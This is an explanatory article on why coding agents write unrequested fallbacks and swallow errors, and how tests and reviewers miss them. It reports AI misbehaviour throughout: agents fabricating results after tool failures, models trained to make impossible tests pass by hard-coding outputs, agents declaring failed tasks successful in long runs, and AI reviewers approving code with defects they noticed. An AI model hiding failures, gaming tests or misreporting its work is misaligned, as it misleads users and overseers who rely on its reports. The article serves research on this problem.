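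The 1.9% and 2.4% are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents hide failures. If complaints about slow agents doubled, both shares would fall even if agents hid just as many failures as before.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well the Reddit figures reflect experience by surveying 73 regular users of AI agents. Each person read descriptions of five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Four of the 17 people asked about deceptive optimization said they had experienced it. The categories' ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking in the survey (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The survey can't reliably show the true rates either, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category and they could report only failures they knew about.

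The participants also considered the more severe failures harder to notice, and were more likely to have experienced the kinds of failure that are easy to notice. If the same is true of code, complaints will underrepresent the most damaging fallbacks.

### Agents that make up results

Agents also hide failures in their answers, not only in the code they write. They call tools, such as programs that search files or query a database, and these can fail. In the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports rates of 10% to 25%, including cases where the agent invented a reason for not giving a value.

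In both studies, how often agents fabricated depended heavily on the type of failure. When a tool refused a request outright, agents tended to report the failure. When a tool returned incomplete data, agents fabricated in up to 38% of runs in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* concludes that most of the fabrication happened because the tool's response didn't indicate a failure, so the agent had to notice the problem itself.

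These percentages describe answers, so they can't be added to the figures for code. But they suggest that an agent's fallbacks can mislead the agent as well as its user. If an agent runs the invoice program while the rate service is down, it gets an ordinary total and no error. An agent that would have reported an expired subscription can't do so, because nothing in the output shows one.

### Counting requests and code together

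AIRA counts patterns in code without using the request. Nanda and colleagues compared agents' actions with users' requests, but did not separate fallbacks from other changes. Measuring the rate of unrequested fallbacks would require identifying the fallbacks in an agent's code and checking them against the user's request.

A researcher could collect agents' changes along with the requests that prompted them, and have two programmers read every handler, default, fallback and shim. The programmers would mark each one as requested, necessary for the task or neither, and record whether it hides a failure. They would also count the handlers that a task needed but the agent left out, because otherwise an agent that never handled errors would get a perfect score even if its code crashed on bad input. Reviewing human pull requests the same way would show how much of the behavior is particular to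 agents.

Researchers could use 33,596 of the pull requests in AIDev to estimate how often the agents of mid-2025 swallowed errors or added fallbacks without being asked. For these pull requests, Li and colleagues also provide comments, reviews and related issues, which may show what somebody asked for. To study newer agents, researchers would need fresh pull requests or a set of test tasks, including some in which a file is missing or a service is down.

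## Why do coding agents write this code?

No published experiment settles this question. There are four main explanations: training that rewards code for passing automatic tests, training that rewards code people approve of, imitation of human programmers, and the agent's not knowing which errors can happen. More than one may be right, and the evidence for each is indirect.

The first three concern how AI companies train a model. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes a lot of published code. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, shape how it responds to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a person or another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

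### Rewards for passing tests

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, posted in October 2025 that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", even extremely unlikely ones. He blamed reinforcement learning, but wrote that he didn't know what AI companies do during it. His example was an absurdly careful function for dividing one number by another. The example may have been partly a joke, since several replies quote the function's message "Division succeeded without known trauma".

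Goedecke's best guess is the same. He reasons that code with a fallback is more likely to succeed during training, so models learn to include one. He also mentions that companies might ask for fallbacks on purpose, for example in an agent's hidden instructions, but he doubts it. Both explanations are conjecture based on how the finished models behave.

The mechanism is easy to illustrate. Suppose the invoice program from earlier is a training task, and the computer that runs it has no internet access, so every request to the exchange rate service fails. The grader is this test:

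```python
def test_total():
    assert nightly_total([Invoice(500, "EUR")]) == 500
```

The second line checks that a single invoice for 500 euros gives a total of 500. If the agent wrote no handler, the program crashes and the attempt scores 0. If the agent wrote `except Exception: return 1.0`, the total is 500 and the attempt scores 1. Training then makes the agent more likely to write that handler in its next program, even if that program has nothing to do with invoices.

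A small model shows how strong this effect could be. Let *p* be the probability that the intended method fails during a training attempt, and *q* the probability that the substitute passes the test when that happens. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected rewards are:

```
without a fallback:  1 - p
with a fallback:     (1 - p) + p × q
difference:          p × q
```

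If the method fails in 10% of attempts and the substitute passes the test in 80% of those, the fallback raises the average score from 0.90 to 0.98. The fallback doesn't raise the score if the method never fails or the substitute never passes.

Now suppose the grader also checks for silent substitutes. If one has run, the grader detects it with probability *d* and subtracts a penalty *c*. The gain from the fallback becomes *p* × (*q* − *d* × *c*), which is negative when *d* × *c* is greater than *q*. In the example, a grader that detects half of the substitutes would need a penalty above 1.6, which is more than the reward for passing.

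That calculation assumes that the grader checks only what the program does. A grader that reads the code can find the handler even in the 90% of attempts where it never runs. The gain is then *p* × *q* − *d* × *c*, and with the same numbers, a penalty above 0.16 makes it negative. But this grader would have to recognise which handlers the task needs, because penalising every handler would teach the model to leave out the useful ones too.

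According to this explanation, the behavior depends on the tests used in training. Some tests check that a program raises the right error when a file is missing, and code that silently falls back fails them. A model trained on many such tests should therefore write fewer silent fallbacks. If it wrote just as many, or if models already wrote as many before reinforcement learning began, the explanation would be wrong or at least unnecessary.

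### Learning what the grader wants

AI companies rarely publish their training tests, so outsiders can't measure *q*. But there is some evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to its grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

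The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that OpenAI's automatic grader scores `try`/`except` with a fallback higher, while users prefer code that fails fast. For another copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote Python for ordinary tasks. If the first copy used more handlers than the second, its code followed the grader's scoring over users' preferences.

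The experiment repeated this with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of building a list. It also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. Averaged over the three style choices and 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between users, the leadership and the EU changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

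This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to write whatever it has learned its grader favors. But Højmark and colleagues invented the grader's preferences, and chose error handling because they considered it a neutral matter of style, so the result doesn't show that real graders favor fallbacks. The study also covers only one training run.

One example does show a supposed preference leading to elaborate error handling for a simple task. The researchers had trained another model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to please the company's leadership, and gave it documents in which the leadership favored `try`/`except`. When asked for a function that replaces "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, the model planned a separate handler for each layer of the code, plus a general fallback.

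The paper's more direct evidence doesn't favor the reinforcement learning explanation. Before training on any invented documents, the four o3 checkpoints solved 100 kinds of short Python task. The share of answers with `try`/`except` was about the same at every checkpoint, either near zero or near 100%, so there is no sign that the run changed it much. This is weak evidence, because the first checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning. If nearly all of its answers contained a handler, the share also had little room to rise. And a fallback has little chance to earn a reward in a short task with no file or network connection.

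Two other models in the study had learned to cheat on tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks where only passing the tests counted. Højmark and colleagues gave both models tasks that included an impossible test, which contradicted another test by requiring a different output for the same input. The model based on gpt-oss-120b made the impossible test pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model, mostly by writing code that returned the required value for that one input. Like a silent default, such a value passes a check even though the code hasn't done the work the check was meant to confirm.

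But the second model, based on Kimi K2.5, almost never wrote `try`/`except` on one set of coding tasks, and neither did the original Kimi K2.5. So rewards for passing tests can teach a model to cheat without making it write more error handlers.

### Human approval

People can reward fallbacks for much the same reason as tests do. Parris calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. People who compare a model's answers tend to penalise a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong or incomplete result. Training on many such comparisons makes the model more likely to write code that appears to work, whether or not it works when something fails.

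The formula from the previous explanation still applies if *q* is the probability that a person accepts the substitute. *q* could be higher for a person than for a test, because a test contains the right answer, which a person may not know. A rater who runs the invoice program and sees a total of €500,000 cannot tell that it should be €480,000.

A human rater who skims the code may also take an error handler as a sign of care and rate the code higher, even if the handler never runs and so doesn't affect the test score. If approval matters more than tests in training, agents would be likely to add handlers even where nothing failed during training, along with reassuring comments and log messages.

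Twiss, who ran the experiment with the missing data column, partly blames the users of coding assistants. According to *Are AI Coding Assistants Getting Worse?*, a summary of Twiss's article, inexperienced users have lowered the quality of the data that the models learn from. This could happen if users run the code once, see no error and accept it, and a company then treats their acceptance as a sign of good code. DAPLab describes a related gap in vibe coding, where users base their requests on what they can see while agents work from the code. These users would not see an error that the code swallows.

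But ratings could also discourage broad catches if the raters were experienced programmers who read the answers closely. Nearly 7,000 people liked Karpathy's post, so many programmers seem to dislike this code when they notice it. The hypothesis depends on who the raters are and how much time they have, which companies seldom disclose.

Parris compared files written by agents and by people, and found that the agents' files suppressed exceptions more often. The hypothesis predicts this, but so do the other explanations that involve rewards, so the comparison doesn't show the cause. The hypothesis also predicts more fallbacks and more functions that return `None` ambiguously, since both keep a program running, but the two groups were about equal on those checks. Parris concludes that the pattern is real but varies by language and type of problem. The results could also mean that the cause is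 more specific than a general preference for hiding failures.

Parris also compares the AIRA scanner with an AI judge, MiniMax M2, on the same three files. In two of them, the scanner reported failures on 7 and 8 checks, and the model passed the code on all of those checks. In the third, the model's results differed from the scanner's on 2 of the 7 checks that the scanner reported as failures. If a company used a judge like this in training, *d* in the formula would be close to zero. However, three files from one project are a very small sample, and some of the code the scanner flagged may have been acceptable.

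### Imitation

Coding agents may write what people write, including bad error handlers like those Yuan and colleagues found. Tutorials may add to the problem, because an author who wants an example to run on every reader's computer has a reason to catch every error.

The code that models learn from also contains many fallbacks. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CATCHALL*, collected 120,000 error handlers from 3,200 open-source Android projects to help a model write new ones. Their instructions to the model include a sample of the kind of pattern it should extract from human handlers. In Python it would look roughly like this:

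```python
try:
    value = api_call()
except Exception as err:
    log(err)
    value = default_fallback()
```

If the call fails, the code logs the error and continues with a default value. The original Java code catches `RuntimeException`, a broad category that includes many programming mistakes. The sample doesn't show how common the pattern is, but the researchers treated it as an ordinary way for people to handle errors. Their main example from a real app, WordPress for Android, also uses fallback logic.

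If agents were only imitating human code, they would do this about as often as people. Parris came closest to measuring this, finding that about 19% of human files suppressed exceptions, compared with 28% of agent files. Imitation could therefore account for roughly two thirds of the agents' rate. It could account for all of their fallbacks, which were equally common in both groups.

Imitation could still explain the remaining third despite these figures, because Parris's sample may not resemble the models' training data. A company chooses which code to include in that data and how often to repeat it. It may also train a model on sample answers written by other models, and an agent that imitates those answers could write more handlers than the average programmer without being rewarded for it.

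Twiss's test provides a stronger objection. In it, GPT-5's responses hid a problem that GPT-4's responses usually pointed out. Both models were trained on large amounts of public code, so the difference probably comes from later training, unless the wording of the prompt alone caused it.

If agents are imitating code, their error handling should also depend on the code around it. When adding a function, an agent should write fewer handlers in a project that lets errors through than in one full of broad catches. If it wrote the same `except Exception` in both, it would be following a habit of its own.

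### Missing knowledge

A programmer who doesn't know which errors can occur has a reason to guard against all of them. The function `fetch_rate` might fail because the network is down, the service is slow, the subscription has expired or the reply is in an unexpected format. Each failure may raise a different type of exception. An agent that has never called the service can look up each type, or it can write `except Exception` and catch them all in one line.

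The order in which an agent builds a program can make this worse. Agents often write a whole feature at once, including the database, the calculations and the page that users see, before running any of it. No errors have occurred yet, so the agent has to guess which ones to handle. If it repeats a wrong guess in every layer, each layer gets an unnecessary handler. A programmer who first gets one simple case working from end to end can see which errors occur and where, and then write handlers for those.

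The CatchAll study tested what happens when a model has more information. Its method gives the model three things: a map of which function calls can raise which errors, a trace of the calls that lead to the code in question, and patterns from similar handlers in other projects. The researchers removed 100 handlers from four Android apps, had GPT-4o write replacements, and ran tests that trigger the errors:

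| What GPT-4o received | Handlers that passed |
|---|---|
| Only the code that might fail | 13% |
| Related code from the same project, found by a tool called RepoCoder | 25% |
| Everything in CatchAll | 29% |
| CatchAll without the map of calls and errors | 9% |

Code from the rest of the project nearly doubled the success rate. The difference between 25% and 29% is only four handlers and could be due to chance. Without the map, the model did no better than with the isolated code, even though it still had the call trace and the patterns. The map's information about errors therefore seems to have mattered most.

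Knowledge also helped the model choose specific exception types, which makes a broad catch less necessary. In a larger set of 1,000 handlers, GPT-4o chose the same type as the human programmer 39% of the time when given only the isolated code, and 54% with CatchAll.

But Tao and colleagues told the model where to put each handler, so writing none was not an option. Their results show that knowledge improves handlers, but not whether it prevents unnecessary ones. A handler also counted as correct if it passed the tests, and a fallback could pass if the human programmer had written one. GPT-4o is now an old model, and even the best method failed on 71 of the 100 handlers.

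Today's agents can search a codebase, read documentation and run the program, so they have less reason to guess than GPT-4o did in this experiment. If ignorance is the main cause, agents that use these tools before writing a handler should rarely write a broad one. Nobody appears to have measured this.

Ignorance also can't explain the cases in which the agent knew what had gone wrong. Twiss's models received an error message that showed the problem, and the agent that replaced a dataset with random numbers had just seen PyTorch freeze. Both had a known problem they couldn't solve, rather than an unknown error to guard against, and they produced something that looked like a solution.

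### How training could amplify a habit

Imitation and rewards could also work together. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows at least occasionally, so the habits it picks up from human code may determine which shortcuts it learns later. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses simple simulations to explore how a model's starting point affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. One of its main ideas is a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which behavior that is already common gains the most.

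A simplified form of training shows how fallbacks can become more common. The model writes 1,000 programs, and the company trains it to write more like the ones that pass the tests. Suppose 190 of the programs (19%) contain a fallback and, as in the earlier example, the pass rate is 98% with a fallback and 90% without. Then about 186 of the programs with a fallback pass, along with 729 of the other 810. Fallbacks now appear in a little over 20% of the programs that the model learns from.

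| Share with a fallback at the start | After one round | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 20.3% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.17% |

Over six rounds, the common habit rises by nine percentage points and the rare one barely rises, although both receive the same reward. The first row begins and ends near the rates for suppressed exceptions in Parris's human and agent files. A modest reward could therefore produce a difference of that size if the habit was already common. The match is not evidence that training worked this way, because the pass rates and the number of rounds are invented.

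Researchers have begun to study this kind of process in real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many kinds of tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model, proposes something similar for models that reason about their reward.

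A broad catch might be such a strategy, since the same two lines fit into almost any program. Knowing one service's errors in detail helps only with programs that use that service. If so, broad catches should become more common as companies add more kinds of coding task to training. This is an extrapolation, because both works are mainly about reward-seeking and neither measures error handling.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

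The most informative experiment would give the same coding tasks to checkpoints of one model saved before and after each stage of training. Some tasks would include a missing file or a broken service. Programmers would compare the code with the requests, as in the proposed count of unrequested fallbacks, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | What should happen to unrequested fallbacks | How to check it |
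|---|---|---|
| Rewards for passing tests | They increase after reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Repeat that stage with tests that reject silent substitutes |
| Human approval | They increase after training on people's ratings | Repeat that stage with raters who see what the program does when something fails |
| Imitation | They are already common after the first stage and change little | Place the same tasks in projects with many broad catches and with few |
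| Missing knowledge | They decrease at any stage when the model knows which errors can occur | Add a list of the possible errors to half of the requests |

Researchers would need about 350 tasks for each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 19% and 28% at the usual statistical threshold. They would need more to find out whether a list of possible errors helps some checkpoints more than others.

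The earliest checkpoint is awkward to test because a model that has only learned to predict text may not follow instructions. Researchers could give it the first line of a function and a comment describing the task, and let it continue. They should give the later checkpoints the task in the same form, since different wording could also change the number of handlers.

Companies may also mix the stages, for example by rewarding an answer for passing tests and for pleasing a rater at the same time. Comparing checkpoints wouldn't separate the effects of the two rewards. Researchers would have to train several copies of one checkpoint, changing only a single reward, and compare the results. This costs far more than testing existing checkpoints, but only this part of the experiment could show what a particular reward does.

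Parris proposes a smaller version of the experiment, which compares a model before any human feedback with the same model afterwards. This would help show whether the behavior comes from imitation or later training. Outside researchers could run this version now on models whose developers publish both stages. The full experiment needs a company's cooperation, which Højmark and colleagues had from OpenAI.

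## Why do tests and reviewers let it through?

Tests usually run while everything a program depends on is working, so the error handler never runs and can't make a test fail. Reviewers can see the handler, but they can't tell from the changed lines alone whether it will hide something important. Many agent-written changes are also merged without any recorded human review.

### One function and two tests

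Here again is the function from the invoice program that returns a made-up rate of 1.0 when its request to the exchange rate service fails:

```python
def rate_to_euros(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

If the function is in a file called `rates`, an ordinary test might look like this:

```python
def test_rate():
    assert rates.rate_to_euros("USD") > 0
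```

The test requests the dollar rate and passes if the answer is above 0. It can't require exactly 0.90, because the real rate changes every day. When the subscription expires, the function returns 1.0 instead of the real rate and the test still passes, so it would have passed on all 30 nights when the company's totals were wrong.

Programmers often replace an outside service with a stand-in that always returns the same value, such as 0.90, so the test can check for that exact number. But the stand-in never fails, so the error handler doesn't run.

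To catch the problem, a test has to make the request fail:

```python
def broken(currency):
    raise ConnectionError("service is down")

def test_service_down(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(rates, "fetch_rate", broken)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        rates.rate_to_euros("USD")
```

The function `broken` only raises an error. `monkeypatch`, a tool in the testing library pytest, replaces `fetch_rate` with `broken` until the test ends. The last two lines pass only if the error gets out of `rate_to_euros`. The agent's handler catches the error, so the test fails until somebody removes the handler.

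Before writing `test_service_down`, somebody has to decide that the program should stop when the service is down. An agent that has just written the fallback may assume the program should keep running and end the test with `assert rates.rate_to_euros("USD") == 1.0`. That version also runs the handler, but it protects the made-up rate because it will fail if a programmer later deletes the fallback.

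Agents have had trouble writing tests that reject plausible wrong answers. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write tests that pass on the correct fix for a bug and fail on several incorrect fixes. The highest success rate in any of the three programming languages was 25%. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, are no longer current, and the incorrect fixes weren't specifically fallbacks.

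### How much error handling do tests run?

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, the source of the earlier figures on how much error handling agents write, provides the most direct measurement. The study started with 8,469 Python and Java pull requests from the AIDev dataset and kept the 4,882 that changed code rather than only comments or other files. Of these, 4,387 changed the program itself, and 49.6% of those also added or edited tests.

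To find out which lines the tests ran, the researchers had to build each project and run its tests. They managed this for 1,664 merged pull requests in Python and 213 in Java. For each kind of code, they then calculated a miss rate, which is the share of the agents' new executable lines that no test ran. The tests included both the project's existing ones and any that the agent wrote.

| Kind of line | Missed in Python | Missed in Java |
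|---|---|---|
| Error handling (`try` and `except` or `catch`) | 81.0% of 1,356 lines | 86.0% of 43 lines |
| Raising an error | 82.3% of 536 | 67.5% of 80 |
| Calling a function | 73.6% of 4,516 | 36.7% of 403 |
| Returning a value | 71.4% of 2,189 | 39.8% of 367 |
| Storing a value | 63.1% of 9,472 | 16.1% of 671 |

In Python, the tests missed most of the new code of every kind in the table. They missed error handling more often than average, but much of the 81% reflects poor testing in general. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the project's existing tests didn't run any of the changed lines. Error handling stands out far more in Java, but the Java figure is based on only 43 lines, and the tests missed 37 of them.

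Writing more tests didn't necessarily help. In the 605 Python pull requests where the agent changed tests, those changes increased coverage of the agent's own new lines only 22.5% of the time. Most of the others added tests that ran other code.

A low miss rate wouldn't prove that the handlers were good, because a line counts as covered when a test runs it, even if the test doesn't check the result. If `test_rate` ran while the service was down, it would cover `return 1.0` and still pass. The researchers also labeled each line by the innermost construct around it, so they probably counted a line like `return 1.0` as returning a value, even when it was inside a handler.

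*Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) measured test coverage in 27 long-established Java libraries, which gives a rough human baseline. In the median library, tests ran 82% of all instructions but only about 45% of those inside `catch` blocks, so people also leave much of their error handling untested. This is partly because it is hard to make a network connection or a database fail on demand, and tests that depend on one can pass one day and fail the next.

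The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Lima and colleagues measured whole libraries that people had improved for more than a decade, not newly added lines. They also used mutation testing, in which they put 12,331 artificial bugs into the libraries' error-handling code, one at a time. The tests detected 68% of them, which shows that tests can give some protection even where coverage is low.

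### What a reviewer sees

Suppose `rate_to_euros` originally had no handler, and an agent adds one while working on another part of the report. The reviewer sees a diff, a display of the lines that changed:

```diff
 def rate_to_euros(currency):
-    return fetch_rate(currency)
+    try:
+        return fetch_rate(currency)
+    except Exception:
+        return 1.0
```

A minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and a plus sign marks one it added. The agent summarized the change as "Added robust error handling for currency conversion", and all the tests pass.

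The code is tidy, and the handler looks like a sensible precaution. To see what is wrong with it, the reviewer has to know three things that aren't in the diff. The first is which errors `fetch_rate` can raise, which depends on code in another file and perhaps in a third-party library. The second is where the program uses the rate, which the reviewer can find by searching for calls to `rate_to_euros`. The third is whether the people who read the report would accept a rate of 1.0, which the reviewer may have to ask the accounts department.

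Even working out which errors a handler could catch can take a lot of work, and `except Exception` doesn't show a reviewer any of them. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) traced which exceptions could reach which handlers in 16 Java and C# projects. It linked more than 10,000 handlers to more than 77,000 exception flows, an average of between seven and eight per handler.

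No study appears to have measured how often reviewers notice swallowed errors in agents' code. The closest evidence is about security defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in the Chromium OS project with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects they could recognize from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function, than defects that required running the code or understanding more of the program. They also missed more when a change affected many folders. If the same applies to error handling, reviewers should find an empty `except: pass` more easily than a handler that returns a plausible default like 1.0.

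People can find bad error handling when they look closely. In a small experiment in *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), three developers reviewed one project together and flagged wrong error handling, overcomplicated error handling and functions that returned an error message as if it were a result. One of the three had written the code and could explain its purpose, whereas a reviewer of an agent's pull request may have only the agent to ask.

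Comments on agents' pull requests give only a little more information. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) sorts about 19,000 comments into 12 themes, none of which is error handling. Reviewers may still have raised it in comments sorted under other themes. A comment about a wrong default could fall under logic and features, the largest theme (38.5% of comments), and a request to remove an unnecessary handler could fall under simplifying code (14%).

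Reviewers may have other reasons to approve the handler, although no study seems to have tested them. Objecting to it may look like arguing that the program should crash. The word "robust" in the summary may also lead reviewers to see the change as an improvement. Checking for seriously misleading descriptions wouldn't help, because the agent did add error handling. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, but a pull request with this handler probably wouldn't count as one.

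A reviewer might also overlook that there is no `test_service_down`, because a diff doesn't show missing tests. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that reviewers discuss test files less than other code.

One developer quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) wrote that "plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. But they also reported doing much the same range of checks on both, so their distrust may not lead them to look up what `fetch_rate` can raise.

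### How much human review does agents' code get?

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, state that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Their source is Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, who examined 33,596 pull requests from popular projects in AIDev. In that study, 61.4% is the share with no recorded review by anyone, human or AI. The share without a recorded human review is much higher, at 84%:

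| Recorded reviewers | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| At least one person | 5,350 | 15.9% |

The true rate of human review could be higher than 15.9%, because someone may read a change carefully and accept it without a comment, which leaves no review record. It could also be lower, because the 15.9% includes people who wrote only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") or told an AI tool to fix something. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents (22%).

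Human code doesn't necessarily get more attention. Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests by agents and people in the same projects, and found recorded human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on people's. Reviews of AI-written code may also be longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code.

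For each merged pull request, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a later one that was labeled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. Human annotators checked a sample of these pairs, and the researchers used an AI model to judge whether each of the remaining fixes corrected the original change.

Of the 2,012 changes by agents, 74 (3.7%) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of the 4,063 changes by people (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This suggests that more mistakes get through in agents' code, but the fixes were for bugs of every kind and the data come from 2025.

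The comparison probably misses many hidden fallbacks. In the invoice example, the totals were wrong for 30 nights before anyone noticed, so a fix would have come too late to be counted. If agents write more of these slow-to-notice bugs than people do, the real difference could be larger than 1.62.

Among agents' changes to the same project, those with more review activity were more likely to need a fix later. This is probably because difficult changes get more comments and also contain more mistakes.

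### Do AI reviewers notice?

More than a fifth of the pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined had been reviewed only by AI agents. If AI models have a habit of writing fallbacks, they might also be inclined to accept them. The comparison that Parris made between the AIRA scanner and the AI model MiniMax M2, described earlier for three files, also covered larger parts of the same system:

| Code | Scanner's findings | Model's findings |
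|---|---|---|
| Whole system (1,124 files) | 3,297 | 0 |
| One folder (28 files) | 222 | 5 |
| Another folder (58 files) | 250 | 6 |
| Three single files, combined | 89 | 6 |

Parris reports that the model produced one finding for every 44 from the scanner, but doesn't explain the calculation. The ratio matches only the folder with 28 files, where 222 divided by 5 is about 44. Some of the larger inputs were too long and had been cut off, so the model didn't see all the code, which could explain why it found nothing in the whole system.

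The single files weren't cut off, and their ratio is about 15 to 1. Even this overstates the disagreement if the scanner counts five similar handlers separately and the model describes them in one finding. Comparing whole checks is fairer. Across the three files, the model passed the code on 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner reported as failures.

Parris calls these 17 cases "suppressed", which assumes that the scanner was right. But the scanner can also flag acceptable code, such as a supervisor loop, which a model would be right to pass. A programmer would have to read the code behind all 22 failures to find out whether the scanner or the model was right. The test also used only one model, which is now old, so it shows that two tools disagreed, not how often AI reviewers miss bad handlers.

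A newer test found that a reviewer can notice a defect and still approve the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave Claude 5.5 models fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. At high effort, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 of the wrong fixes and described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the request didn't require the behavior in question, but the researchers didn't check this. An AI reviewer could likewise mention a fallback's default of 1.0 in a comment and still approve the change, and a user who read only the verdict wouldn't learn about the default.

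To object to an unrequested fallback, a reviewer also has to ask whether the code is needed. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, found that AI reviewers tended to miss such questions. They tested Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code on 468 pull requests in which people had raised 1,962 concerns. The agents could read the whole repository but raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of these. The pull requests changed instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, rather than program code. An AI reviewer might do better on code, where it can run tests and trace function calls.

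### Long runs without supervision

An agent can seem more successful when its user checks less of its work. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, an October 2026 blog post, the software trainer Jason Gorman argues that this explains some reports of agents working for hours or days without help. An agent can fail at a task, declare success and carry on, which Gorman calls "silent failing", and the error then spreads into later tasks that depend on it.

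The term refers to an agent's failure to do its job, not to an exception that its code swallows, though one can lead to the other. Suppose the agent builds the currency conversion at midnight while the rate service is down. It runs the program, gets a total of €500,000 with no error and marks the task as finished. It then builds a monthly summary from the nightly totals and tests the summary against the numbers it has just produced, and those tests pass too.

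Small failure rates add up over a long run. If an agent completes 20 tasks overnight and each has an independent 3% chance of failing silently, the chance of at least one hidden failure is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, even though the user would still see 20 completed tasks in the morning.

Gorman writes that mutation testing usually shows a high probability that the resulting code is broken without its owners knowing, and mentions a web browser and a C compiler, both built by agents, that didn't work. The post is an opinion piece with no count of how many long runs fail this way. Silent failures alone don't justify Gorman's doubt that reliable long runs will ever be possible with this kind of technology, but they do make an uninterrupted run weak evidence of success. If the agent had let the error through at midnight, the run might have stopped after one task, but the user would have known that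 the rate service needed attention.

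## What prevents it?

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for unrequested fallbacks specifically, so the evidence comes from studies of coding rules in general. The clearest result is that agents follow rules more often when a separate program enforces them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in a project's AGENTS.md file into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. But a program can enforce a rule only if it can recognize a violation, and a bad fallback can look exactly like a good one.

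### Visibility and necessity

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to write such code. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published sample instructions for this, but they forbid different things.

OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex includes error-handling rules in a system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. The agent may not use broad catches, silent defaults or "success-shaped fallbacks", or return early on invalid input without a log entry or a notification. It must "propagate or surface errors explicitly rather than swallowing them".

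A sample prompt in Anthropic's general prompting guide tells the model not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen". It also tells the model to trust the program's own code and validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and outside services.

This version of the invoice program has two additions that nobody requested:

```python
def nightly_total(invoices):
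    if invoices is None:
        raise ValueError("no list of invoices")
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        try:
            rate = fetch_rate(invoice.currency)
        except Exception:
            rate = 1.0
        total = total + invoice.amount * rate
    return total
```

The second and third lines stop the program with a clear error if the function receives nothing instead of a list. Suppose the function has only one caller, which always passes a list, so the error can't occur. The other addition is the familiar handler that uses a rate of 1.0.

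| Addition | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a missing list | Allowed, because the error is visible | Forbidden, because it can't happen |
| Rate of 1.0 after a failed request | Forbidden, because it hides the failure | Not clearly forbidden, because an outside service can fail |

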